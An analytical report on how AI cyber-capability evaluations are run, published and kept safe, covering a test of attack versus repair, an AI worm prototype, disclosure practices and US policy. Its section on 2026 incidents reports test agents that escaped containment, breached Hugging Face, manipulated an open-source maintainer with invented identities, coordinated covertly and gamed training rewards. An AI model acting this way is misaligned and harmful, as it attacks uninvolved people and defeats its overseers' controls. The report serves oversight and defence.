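In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better at attacking software or repairing it. They built five test environments around flaws with no published solutions, so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unrepaired, and the fifth was a variant they constructed. Seven combinations of model and harness had up to three hours for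 each task and received a score between 0 and 1 for writing an exploit or for repairing the flaw without breaking the program.

Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. In the environment with the widest gap, attacks averaged 0.60 and repairs 0.08. The researchers also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, but that difference could be due to chance.

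Heldt and colleagues then looked at whether repairs lasted. In 117 rounds, an AI defender changed the code and an AI attacker, which could read the changes, tried again. The attacker won 115 of them, but this exaggerates its skill because it also won whenever the repair broke the program. The researchers checked only five rounds in detail. A separate count, which is easier to interpret, covered 524 periods in which the defender had stopped the original exploit. Another exploit still worked in 92 of them, or about 18 per cent. Some of these repairs were unfinished, but the result suggests that evaluators should check whether a slightly different exploit gets past a repair before they publish the original.

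The study didn't test the effect of publishing anything. Its closest test was to give some agents a hint about where the flaw was. Hints raised the average repair score in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the hint improved one of nine repairs and left the other eight unchanged. It improved one of seven attacks, made two worse and left four unchanged. These samples are far too small to show that information generally helps repair more than attack. The researchers also chose software they knew well, so the five environments may not represent software in general.

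Heldt and colleagues published anonymised results and the programs that analyse them. They withheld the exploits, repairs and full records, because a record could have led an attacker to a real flaw that nobody had fixed, and invited other researchers to apply for controlled access. Riegler and colleagues published more, partly because the flaws they tested were in a program they had written themselves.

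Experts are more pessimistic about AI as a whole. Guo and colleagues argue that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because attackers can tolerate errors and need to succeed only once, while defenders must test each repair before installing it. They think defenders could gain the advantage later, for example by using AI to write software with mathematical guarantees of security. The experts they surveyed for another version of the paper expected AI to keep favouring attackers.

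That survey doesn't settle what evaluators should publish, because a particular publication could help defenders more even if AI favours attackers overall. For example, a benchmark that shows which AI repair tools leave flaws behind would be useful to a hospital but of little use to a criminal.

### Facts, and who should bear the risk

Researchers disagree less about publishing scores and exploits than the general argument suggests. Riegler et al. and Heldt et al. both published their scores, and both would tell a software maker about a new flaw before publishing it. The harness and the full record are harder cases, and part of the disagreement about them is factual. Researchers could give moderately skilled people the same model and ask them to attack a test network, giving half of them a published harness and the other half only a written description of it. The difference in their results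 would show how much skill the harness replaces. Researchers could also count how often outsiders with a harness find mistakes in a developer's claims. If outsiders rarely found any, the case for openness would be much weaker.

People could agree on all of this and still disagree about what to publish. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a harness would lead to 20 more break-ins a year at small clinics and prevent 30 at large companies, whose security staff would use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The total would fall by ten, so somebody who cares only about the total would publish. Somebody else could object that publishing would harm the clinics to protect the companies, that the clinics can't repair their systems any faster, and that nobody asked them.

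Withholding a tool also puts some people at risk for the benefit of others. Anthropic chose which firms got Mythos Preview first, and the firms it left out had to defend the same kinds of product with weaker tools. Those firms' customers had no more say in that choice than the clinics would have in the release of a harness. Better measurements could show how much each group loses, but somebody would still have to decide whose losses matter more. At present, the evaluator or developer who holds the material usually makes that decision.

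## How do evaluators decide what to publish and what to withhold?

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues had to decide how much to reveal about a computer worm that runs on AI. They came from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (a Canadian AI research centre), the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on an exploit written in advance, so a single patch could stop them. The new prototype, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reaches.

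The team ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it reached 61.8 per cent of them, or about 20 machines. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network. The network was an easy target because every machine had at least one weakness, had no active defences and could contact all the others. The result shows that such a worm is possible, but not how far it would get inside a well-run company.

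Anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware, so no AI company could cut off the worm's access to it. The worm also exploited many different weaknesses, so no single software maker could stop it with a patch. The team therefore had nobody obvious to report this dangerous finding to.

### What the Toronto team released

Before publishing, the team worked with the university's research and information security offices. It also took the findings to Canadian science, security and defence authorities and asked how to disclose them without helping attackers. It then altered the paper substantially. The public version leaves out the name of the model, how the harness organises the model's reasoning, and most of the tools the harness provides. The code is private, and the team is working with the university on a vetting process for qualified researchers who want it for defensive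 work. The team had also limited the possible damage by never giving the worm any means of hiding.

The paper still describes the test network, how often each kind of attack succeeded, and the traces the worm leaves, which security staff can look for.

The team withheld the right things, since Guan and colleagues say that the harness, more than the model, made the worm work. But withholding them means outsiders can't repeat the experiment from the public paper, or check whether the 61.8 per cent figure depends on a lucky choice of model. This is awkward for researchers who call for "rigorous, transparent evaluation" of what models can do.

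Evaluators justify publishing at all by arguing that criminals and government hackers are probably doing similar work, and that defenders need time to prepare. This argument is better than the claim that another university would soon have published similar work, which Shevlane and Dafoe reject, but it depends on a guess about what attackers are doing in private.

Press reaction was mostly about the threat, and neither article cited here quotes anyone who thought the team had published too much or too little. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said there is usually a large gap between what works in a laboratory and what causes serious damage outside it. He called AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" and said their odd behaviour can set off alarms. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University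 of Toronto, wanted AI companies to share their defensive tools more widely. He told Scientific American, in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, that the work was a "wake-up call". Lie was not on the team, but he works at the same university and had commented on a draft.

Guan and colleagues found they had to design new institutional processes for this research. They want the field to agree on criteria for deciding which technical details to withhold, and on the conditions under which vetted researchers can see the withheld details. They suggest borrowing from biosecurity, where reviewers already weigh research that could help someone make a weapon, and from the way security researchers disclose software flaws.

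### Telling the software's maker first

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the most established procedure available. In the early 2000s, some software makers used the private period before publication to stall, or threatened to sue, and some researchers responded by publishing flaws without warning. Many researchers now set a deadline so a maker can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

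*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes two such deadlines as they stood in mid-2025. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, gave makers 90 days to release a fix, then waited another 30 days before publishing the details. A maker could ask for 14 extra days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had 7 days instead of 90. The Zero Day Initiative allowed 120 days.

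Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on makers to repair flaws but doesn't help customers who are slow to install the repairs. If a maker released a repair on day 60, Project Zero would publish the details of the flaw on day 90, leaving users 30 days to install it. A hospital that took 471 days, the average cited by Guo and colleagues, would then be exposed for more than a year to anyone who had read the details.

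Evaluators have a larger problem when there is no vendor to notify about a finding. Happe and Cito give the example of Incalmo, a system that helps language models attack networks in several steps. Its developers said they were withholding their code during disclosure, but they had tested it on an artificial network, and Happe and Cito reasonably ask who they could be disclosing anything to. The Toronto team had the same problem and went to the government instead.

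Happe and Cito argue that if a model discovers a flaw in real software, the evaluator should report it in the usual way. They think evaluators can release harnesses and prompts, because these resemble the general hacking tools that security professionals have long shared openly. They accept that a tool that acts by itself can do more damage, but they think a person should be kept in control of it. That works for a careful user, but an attacker who downloads the tool can remove the step where a person approves each action.

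Happe and Cito also looked at how researchers had handled the question in papers covering 15 AI hacking prototypes. The papers discussed ethics to some extent for 13 of the 15, and researchers had released the code or other materials for ten. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board. The most common justification was that defenders need to prepare. Happe and Cito have a stake in this, since three of the prototypes were their own and they had released all three.

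Some of the ethical discussion was thin. Incalmo's developers reported full success in five of ten test networks and partial success in nine, but also said the system had too few exploits to do much harm in practice. Those two claims are hard to reconcile. Shared redaction criteria would at least make researchers describe their tool the same way in the results and the ethics section.

### How exploit writers decide

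Security researchers have been deciding what to publish for decades, often with nobody to approve the decision. For their 2026 USENIX Security paper, *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw. These range from a few lines that crash an application to a finished tool that takes over a computer when someone types in its address.

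The title comes from one participant's comparison to a knife, which can feed a family or kill someone, whatever its maker intended. Several of the 16 participants reasoned this way, and the researchers think it helps them live with the risk of misuse. Others had changed their habits after something went wrong. One had helped write a complete exploit that "ended up in the wrong hands" and was used against several organisations, and then gave up that kind of work.

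Few evaluators saw a simple choice between publishing and withholding. One waits to publish until users have had a few months to install the fix. Another holds back finished attack tools for a year or two. A third gives full details to a national reporting centre but never to the public. A fourth rarely shares working code even with the software's maker, having heard of exploits appearing online days after someone submitted them.

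Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that the maker's response matters most. One participant reported a flaw to Microsoft, heard nothing useful, published the exploit online, and says a fix arrived three days later. Another tried to report flaws in smart lights and was told to go away. People who learn that private reports are ignored and public ones get results will publish sooner next time, whatever the official policy is.

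Sixteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The researchers found participants largely through professional networks, all the participants were men, and people tend to describe their own ethics generously. The study is better evidence of the range of things exploit writers do than of which cause matters most. Still, the point about responsiveness is plausible and easy to act on. The researchers recommend that companies acknowledge a report within 48 hours, assign a technical contact and give regular updates. They also want legal protection for good-faith research, and standards that allow delayed or partial release instead of one deadline for everything.

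AI developers could adopt the first of these now for outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. It would help less with a harness built around a freely available model, since the model's developer can't recall copies people have downloaded.

Delaying publication also protects customers less than it used to. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite a case in which attackers used an exploit within 22 minutes of its publication. An exploit writer who waits a year protects the customers who install a patch within that year, but nearly all the rest become targets on the day of publication.

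### Telling a government first

When no single company can fix the problem, an evaluator could report to a government. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US system for such reports, modelled loosely on how researchers report software flaws. A "dual-use capability" here is something an AI model can do that poses a serious risk to public safety or security but may also be useful for defence.

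An AI company or outside researcher who found such a capability would send the evidence to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders" (agencies and companies able to act on them) before the public heard. For example, if a new model turned out to be very good at finding flaws in power-station software, the government and the developer could use it to find and repair those flaws first. Companies that rent out computing power could also add security and keep better records.

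The attraction is that defenders get time to prepare even when no repair exists. But O’Brien and colleagues identify four gaps that would limit the system:

- Evaluators lack reliable tests, and nobody agrees on which capabilities are dangerous.
- People who find a capability have reasons not to report it.
- The reporting rules that existed in 2024 gave the government information in a form it could not make full use of.
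- For several kinds of risk, no agency was clearly responsible for responding.

Without agreed definitions, companies worried about liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while those worried about losing legal protection might report too little. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal said, without being asked, that the definitions were vague.

The proposal also built on a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Its priorities look dated too. O'Brien and colleagues expected the system to focus on the most advanced models at first, though they noted that better harnesses might let weaker models catch up. The Toronto worm is an example, and a coordinator watching only the leading companies' newest models would have missed it.

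Another objection is that a government that both attacks and defends may not use a researcher's report of a powerful new attack to protect anyone. The NSA kept the exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya for its own use until they leaked. A coordinator outside the intelligence services would reduce this worry, but those services have much of the expertise needed to judge such reports.

### Giving different people different amounts

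Evaluators can also publish one version and share a fuller one privately. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada for the international network of government evaluators, starts from the position that evaluators should be as open as possible. It says they should at least explain the test's purpose and method, which model they tested, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

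It then divides readers into three groups. The public gets enough to understand the result, but nothing that would help an attacker. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, may get more under suitable controls. The model's developer may need everything, including the weaknesses found. If a government institute had run the payroll test, the public might learn that the model succeeded four times in ten, how big the network was and whether anyone was defending it. Another government's institute could receive the harness, and the developer could also see the full records of each attack.

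Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says evaluators can't safely release some materials in full, including cyber datasets. It advises them to explain instead how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps include invented examples. It also favours keeping a large share of any test private, because a developer can use published tasks to generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on those. Holding back only a small sample therefore doesn't protect the test for long. How much to hold back is still in dispute.

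Tiered access depends on the people in the upper tiers keeping the material to themselves. The exploit writers' stories about leaks, one of them second-hand, are a reason to doubt that they always will. Each additional recipient raises the chance that a harness leaks, and a leaked harness can't be revoked the way a password can.

Somebody also has to decide who is trustworthy. A university can check that an applicant works at a known laboratory, which is quick but favours people who are already well connected. The security officer of a small clinic has a legitimate need to know what the worm can do, but has no research record to show a vetting committee. A tool that detects traces of the worm would probably help the clinic more than access to the worm's code, but somebody with access has to build that tool and release it for free.

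### Ethics review at universities and conferences

The Toronto team followed the ethics rules of USENIX Security, one of the main academic conferences in the field. The interview study by Al Alsadi and colleagues, also accepted there, is an example of what such review produces. They report approval from their university's ethics board, identify the groups their research might affect, and explain how they protected each from harm, for instance by anonymizing the interviews.

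Writing this down forces researchers to think about people other than themselves, and reviewers can object if the answers are poor. But university ethics boards mostly exist to protect people who take part in studies. A test in which software attacks 33 virtual machines has no human participants, so a board could approve it, or decline to review it, without considering how criminals might use the results.

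Conference review also comes late. The worm paper appeared online before peer reviewers had assessed it, and a conference can reject a paper but can't remove it from the internet. Conference rules also cover only people who want to publish there. A company that describes its hacking tests in a report on its own website doesn't go through conference review, although its model is likely to be more capable than anything in a university laboratory.

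A review before the experiment would deal with the timing. A university could ask the team to state in advance which results it would publish, which it would withhold and who would decide unclear cases. The team could change the plan later but would have to explain why. Companies could do the same with an outside reviewer, although a company racing to release a model has much less time for it than a university.

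### STREAM, and what a cyber version would need

STREAM is a checklist for how companies' own reports should describe dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers question-and-answer tests and other benchmarks concerning chemical and biological weapons. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest.

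The score measures how well a company describes its tests. A company could describe a bad test perfectly and score well, because the aim is to give outsiders enough information to see that the test is bad.

STREAM lets a company leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing credit if it has shown them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. A company can also black out the dangerous parts of an example question, as long as readers can still tell how hard the question is.

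*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate STREAM. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one company had done at least part of what STREAM recommends, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

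Leaving out a detail about a test can mislead readers about its results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, when asked to pick a single correct answer. When the test's makers later required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Readers of the original report would have missed this progress. OpenAI did say which format it had used, but not that the format might hide a difference between the models.

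McCaslin and colleagues think it would be "relatively straightforward" to extend STREAM to cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have published such a version. Jackson and colleagues want something similar in spirit, since they argue that the design, scoring and difficulty of cyber tests must be clear and, ideally, open to inspection. Keeping STREAM's six groups, a cyber version might look like this:

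| STREAM group | What a cyber report would need to state | What the developer might show only to an independent party |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which attacker and which stages of an attack the test concerns, and what score would rule the ability out | Dangerous parts of the example task |
| Construction and scoring | The number of tasks or steps, what counts as success, and whether the flaws were public before the model's training ended | The tasks and their solutions |
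| Elicitation | The exact model, its safeguards, the type of harness, the computing budget and any internet access | The harness and prompts |
| Performance | Success in single and repeated attempts, with the uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Full records of attacks |
| Baseline | How human professionals or an earlier model did, and how long they had | Probably nothing |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would overturn it, and any serious disagreement about it | Details of unrepaired flaws |

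Most of this is easy to write down. The elicitation row would be the hardest because it includes the harness, and all three companies' reports fell short on elicitation in 2025.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that the present checklist isn't sufficient for studies of human uplift or for attacks by human experts. A cyber version could hardly omit these, given the expert attacks with GPT-6 Astra and the uplift study by Yu and colleagues. A report on an expert attack would need to include how many experts took part, how long they worked and how much of the attack they carried out themselves.

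Cyber reports could also set a date for releasing what they withhold, which biological reports usually can't do. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may stay dangerous for decades, but an exploit for a particular flaw loses much of its value to attackers once most users have installed the patch. A developer could therefore promise to publish the exploit and the record of the attack some months after that. The report could also give the number of unpatched flaws the test found and whether the software's makers had been told. A harness has no natural release date, so the standard would need a separate rule for it, perhaps a yearly review by the party that has seen it.

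The independent party's statement should also be more specific. In the payroll test, a government institute could truthfully confirm that it had seen the developer's harness without knowing whether the harness worked. A statement that the institute had run the harness ten times and reached the database in three of them would be far more useful. With so few attempts, that result would be consistent with the developer's four. Under the same rule, the Toronto worm team could keep the model and harness secret while an outside laboratory checked whether the worm spreads as far as the paper reports.

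Suppose instead that the institute reached the database nine times in ten. Under STREAM, a company should describe notable disagreements about how to interpret its results, but the company writes the report. It could attribute the difference to harness settings in one sentence, or choose a more agreeable institute for the next model. The company would need to agree, before showing the institute the harness, that the institute could publish its own figure.

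## How should evaluators keep their tests from harming real systems?

An institute that reruns a developer's hacking harness to check a score also risks harming real systems. In the summer of 2026, several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI agents (models whose harness lets them act alone over many steps) had attacked real people and companies during tests. UK AISI, which had been testing advanced models for three years, made the same disclosure.

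### The incidents of summer 2026

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. Each agent's task was to attack the simulated network and, for example, find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI did not intend the agents to attack anything outside the ranges.

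AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to persuade strangers to run harmful code. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts.

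AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures may overstate the difference between the models, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort and later agents built on what earlier ones had left.

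The Hugging Face break-in began when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. It switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Unlike AISI, it intended the agents to work without internet access. The agents got past the controls and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the tests, which included ExploitGym.

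This time the agents did real harm. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private collections of code, obtained passwords or similar credentials and some internal data, reached accounts belonging to customers of two other companies, and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

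On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had caused a security incident that Hugging Face had reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI could have stopped the tests much earlier. In May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages in a way nobody had planned, and some reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

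Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a pattern like OpenAI's, in which agents reached the open internet and attacked outsiders to complete their tasks. These tests also took place before release.

Google and Meta have also reported escapes. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That number is a guess, but a company that wasn't watching its tests closely can't show that it is wrong.

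### Why a safer test can be less informative

Evaluators accept some of this danger when they give a model internet access. A real attacker can read a program's documentation online, download tools and find out who works at the target, so a model without that access may get a score that is too low.

The accident was the first time AISI had seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and a range with no people in it might not have revealed the behaviour. But the open-source maintainer hadn't agreed to take part, and an ethics board would have had good reason to reject the experiment if somebody had proposed it.

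Cutting off internet access doesn't remove the danger. OpenAI had tried to do that, but it also needed stronger barriers and staff who would stop a test when those barriers began to fail. At AISI, narrower permissions would probably have prevented much of what happened.

In some tests, evaluators can use a simulated target instead of a real one. The Toronto team kept its worm on an isolated network, and AISI reported on 28 September that it had used simulations to study attacks on the software supply chain. These attacks, like the one Mythos 5 attempted, target code that other people build into their own products. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it did so without exposing a real project to the model.

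Simulations are weaker tests because an agent may act differently if it can tell the target is fake. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) and tried to hide its location from the agent. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI also couldn't establish when Mythos 5 had distinguished real people from characters in a test, so a good result in a simulation is weak evidence about behaviour outside it.

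Evaluators can also allow limited internet access. In the payroll test, the developer and the government institute could settle their dispute by allowing only a list of approved sites with common tools and documentation, and recording every blocked request. If most of the blocked requests were for more documentation, they could add it to the list and run the test again. The institute would also learn whether the agent tried to get into strangers' accounts, which is important to know, without giving it access to them.

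Measuring how much the restrictions lower the score takes more runs, which increases the danger. Suppose the true success rate is 40 per cent with restricted access and 60 per cent with open access. Evaluators would need about a hundred runs under each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If one run in a thousand attacked an outsider, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one attack in a hundred open runs. At the rate AISI saw in July, an attack would be almost certain. It would make more sense to compare the two conditions on a harmless task that needs similar tools, and use the result to estimate how much the restrictions affect the hacking score.

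### What UK AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced that it had made three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work.

AISI tightened its controls on internet access, and evaluators now have to justify access each time. Its other evaluations already had detailed network controls, but open access had been standard in its cyber tests. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as they improved. It had some warning, because a week before the incident it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

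The institute also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action outside the test's limits while the agent is running. This matters because no one can take back a message once it has reached a stranger. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, similarly warned in August against relying on detection after the event.

Finally, AISI changed its tests. It now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limits in advance what the model could do if it tried. Staff also check that the agent can solve the task in the intended way. In some of the July runs, the instructions had wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise cites "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as part of what went wrong. Evaluators could give agents such an exit by letting them end a run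 and report that they found no permitted solution.

Better instructions alone won't keep tests from harming real systems. AISI found that agents broke out of the task's limits even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Many of the human testers in the study by Yu and colleagues also ignored limits.

AISI called its October changes the first phase of the work. It had resumed most but not all of its testing. In August it was still settling the scope of an outside review with METR and checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 23 October it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project.

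AISI's changes also can't correct the habits that a model learns in training; only its developer can. Sabin reports that some OpenAI models had received rewards in training after exploiting flaws in their environment. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke in to reach the original, copied the answer and got credit for success. A model trained this way may do the same in somebody else's test.

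### The American guidance

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson calls them the US government's most detailed security guidance for AI test environments. The agencies start from the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the systems around them. Their advice to evaluators includes the following:

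- Give an agent only the access its task requires, and where possible let it reach only approved sites, through a gateway that somebody monitors.
- Tell the agent what the task covers and what it must not do.
- Use fresh infrastructure for each test where possible, and restrict communication between agents to planned channels.
- Decide in advance how to respond to particular kinds of misbehaviour, and build ways to stop an agent quickly.
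- Have both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before relying on them. Use AI for this only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems.

The advice about fresh infrastructure and communication fits both the AISI and OpenAI incidents, since agents in each used what others had left for them.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. The limits can be implicit, so AISI's incident would count even though nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. The alert OpenAI received on 27 June would have been at least a near-miss.

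It is less clear whether OpenAI would have stopped the test under this guidance. The agencies tell each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave severity scoring to future work. Guidance on safe conduct therefore has the same problem as capability thresholds. Two companies could score the same alert differently, and only one of them might stop its test.

The agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors and evaluators. According to Johnson, the auditors would assess the companies' controls and monitoring. This is different from checking a model's score, because a laboratory could confirm that a model solved four tasks in ten without noticing that the test network was insecure.

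Few organisations do this work. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about the Hugging Face incident. AISI also chose METR for its own review. Johnson reports that critics want companies to use established cybersecurity firms instead. A mixed team would be better than either, because explaining why an agent acted as it did and tracing what it touched on a network require different skills.

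Outside auditors would also have to examine how companies monitor their agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems for monitoring, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. Experts whom CyberScoop interviewed favoured combining human oversight, AI monitoring and technical controls. That seems right, since on 27 June the monitoring tool worked but OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

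The American guidance and AISI's practice are similar on most points:

| Matter | UK AISI after its incident | US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Evaluators must justify it each time | Approved sites where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| Monitoring | Live, with the power to block actions | Monitoring for unexpected activity, and checks that the monitors work |
| Task design | Checks that the intended solution works | Clear limits and rules for the agent |
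| Resuming after an incident | Three changes before the highest-risk tests resume | Stronger containment first, with senior executives involved in the decision |
| Outside review | A METR review, planned in August | Independent auditors and evaluators |
| Disclosure | A public report, with notice to GitHub and others affected | Notice to affected parties and the government, and public sharing of information |

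An evaluator could follow both without any obvious conflict. The main difference is that AISI describes changes it has made to its own tests, while the American agencies are advising organisations that can ignore them. Two days before the guidance came out, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that two US senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, had urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory.

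Companies can face legal consequences even when the guidance is voluntary. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. But an investigation starts after the event, so evaluators can't use it to decide in advance which controls are good enough.

### How close evaluators are to agreement

Evaluators are closer to agreeing on how to test safely than on thresholds or publication. AISI and the American agencies made similar recommendations within about three months of the incidents, while the signatories at Seoul still had no shared cyber threshold after more than two years.

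One reason is that their interests are more alike. A strict threshold might block a company's profitable release, but no company benefits when its agent breaks into another business. Another reason is that most of the remedies already existed. Security staff have long restricted access, monitored networks and practised their response to break-ins, and the American agencies tie many of their recommendations to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework.

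Safe conduct is also easier to check. An auditor can attack a test environment to see whether its controls hold, but nobody can run an experiment to find out how many criminals would use a new model. A document that tells evaluators to monitor internet access helps attackers very little, so publishing it doesn't cause the dispute that publishing harnesses does.

The agreement is still mostly about principles. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI set out plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and stressed that it wasn't trying to impose requirements. Evaluators would still need a common severity scale, a rule for when to stop a test, and some idea of how much realism they are willing to give up.

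That last question could revive the dispute about thresholds. In the payroll test, a developer that refuses internet access protects other people's systems but also lowers its model's score. If it has promised to act at 50 per cent, a score of 40 per cent from a restricted test lets it release the model on schedule. The government institute can't tell whether the developer is being careful or looking for an excuse. The developer could reduce that doubt by publishing the restrictions with the score and allowing for them when deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

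## How does the classified US threshold work, and what has it led to?

A developer that picks its own test conditions and threshold can easily choose ones that let it release a model on schedule. The United States has assigned its security agencies to set a separate, classified threshold. A developer can't tell how close its model is to that threshold unless the government tells it, and the public can't see the threshold at all.

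The policy began with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a process for the most capable models. NIST and several White House offices had only a consulting role. The process works like this:

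1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director (who runs the White House's cybersecurity office), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
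4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect the developer's secrets.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step the developer takes is voluntary. The section also says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, so they can still use powers they have under other laws.

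Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define who can be a trusted partner, how long their early access lasts, or when everybody else gets the model. The 30 days of review come before release to the partners, not before public release as press reports described. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March, but the order sets no date for the public. Just Security concludes that the government and a developer could limit access to themselves and the partners indefinitely. That would require the developer's continued agreement.

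Thirty days is probably enough to test a model but not to fix the flaws it finds, since even the very large technology firms in Mosk's study usually took more than 90 days. The government originally planned on 90 days but cut the period to win over sceptical companies, according to press reports cited by Just Security.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. A major developer could decline to take part, or the definition of a covered model could be too narrow. Government systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models would also be attractive targets for hackers.

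### The Fable 5 shutdown

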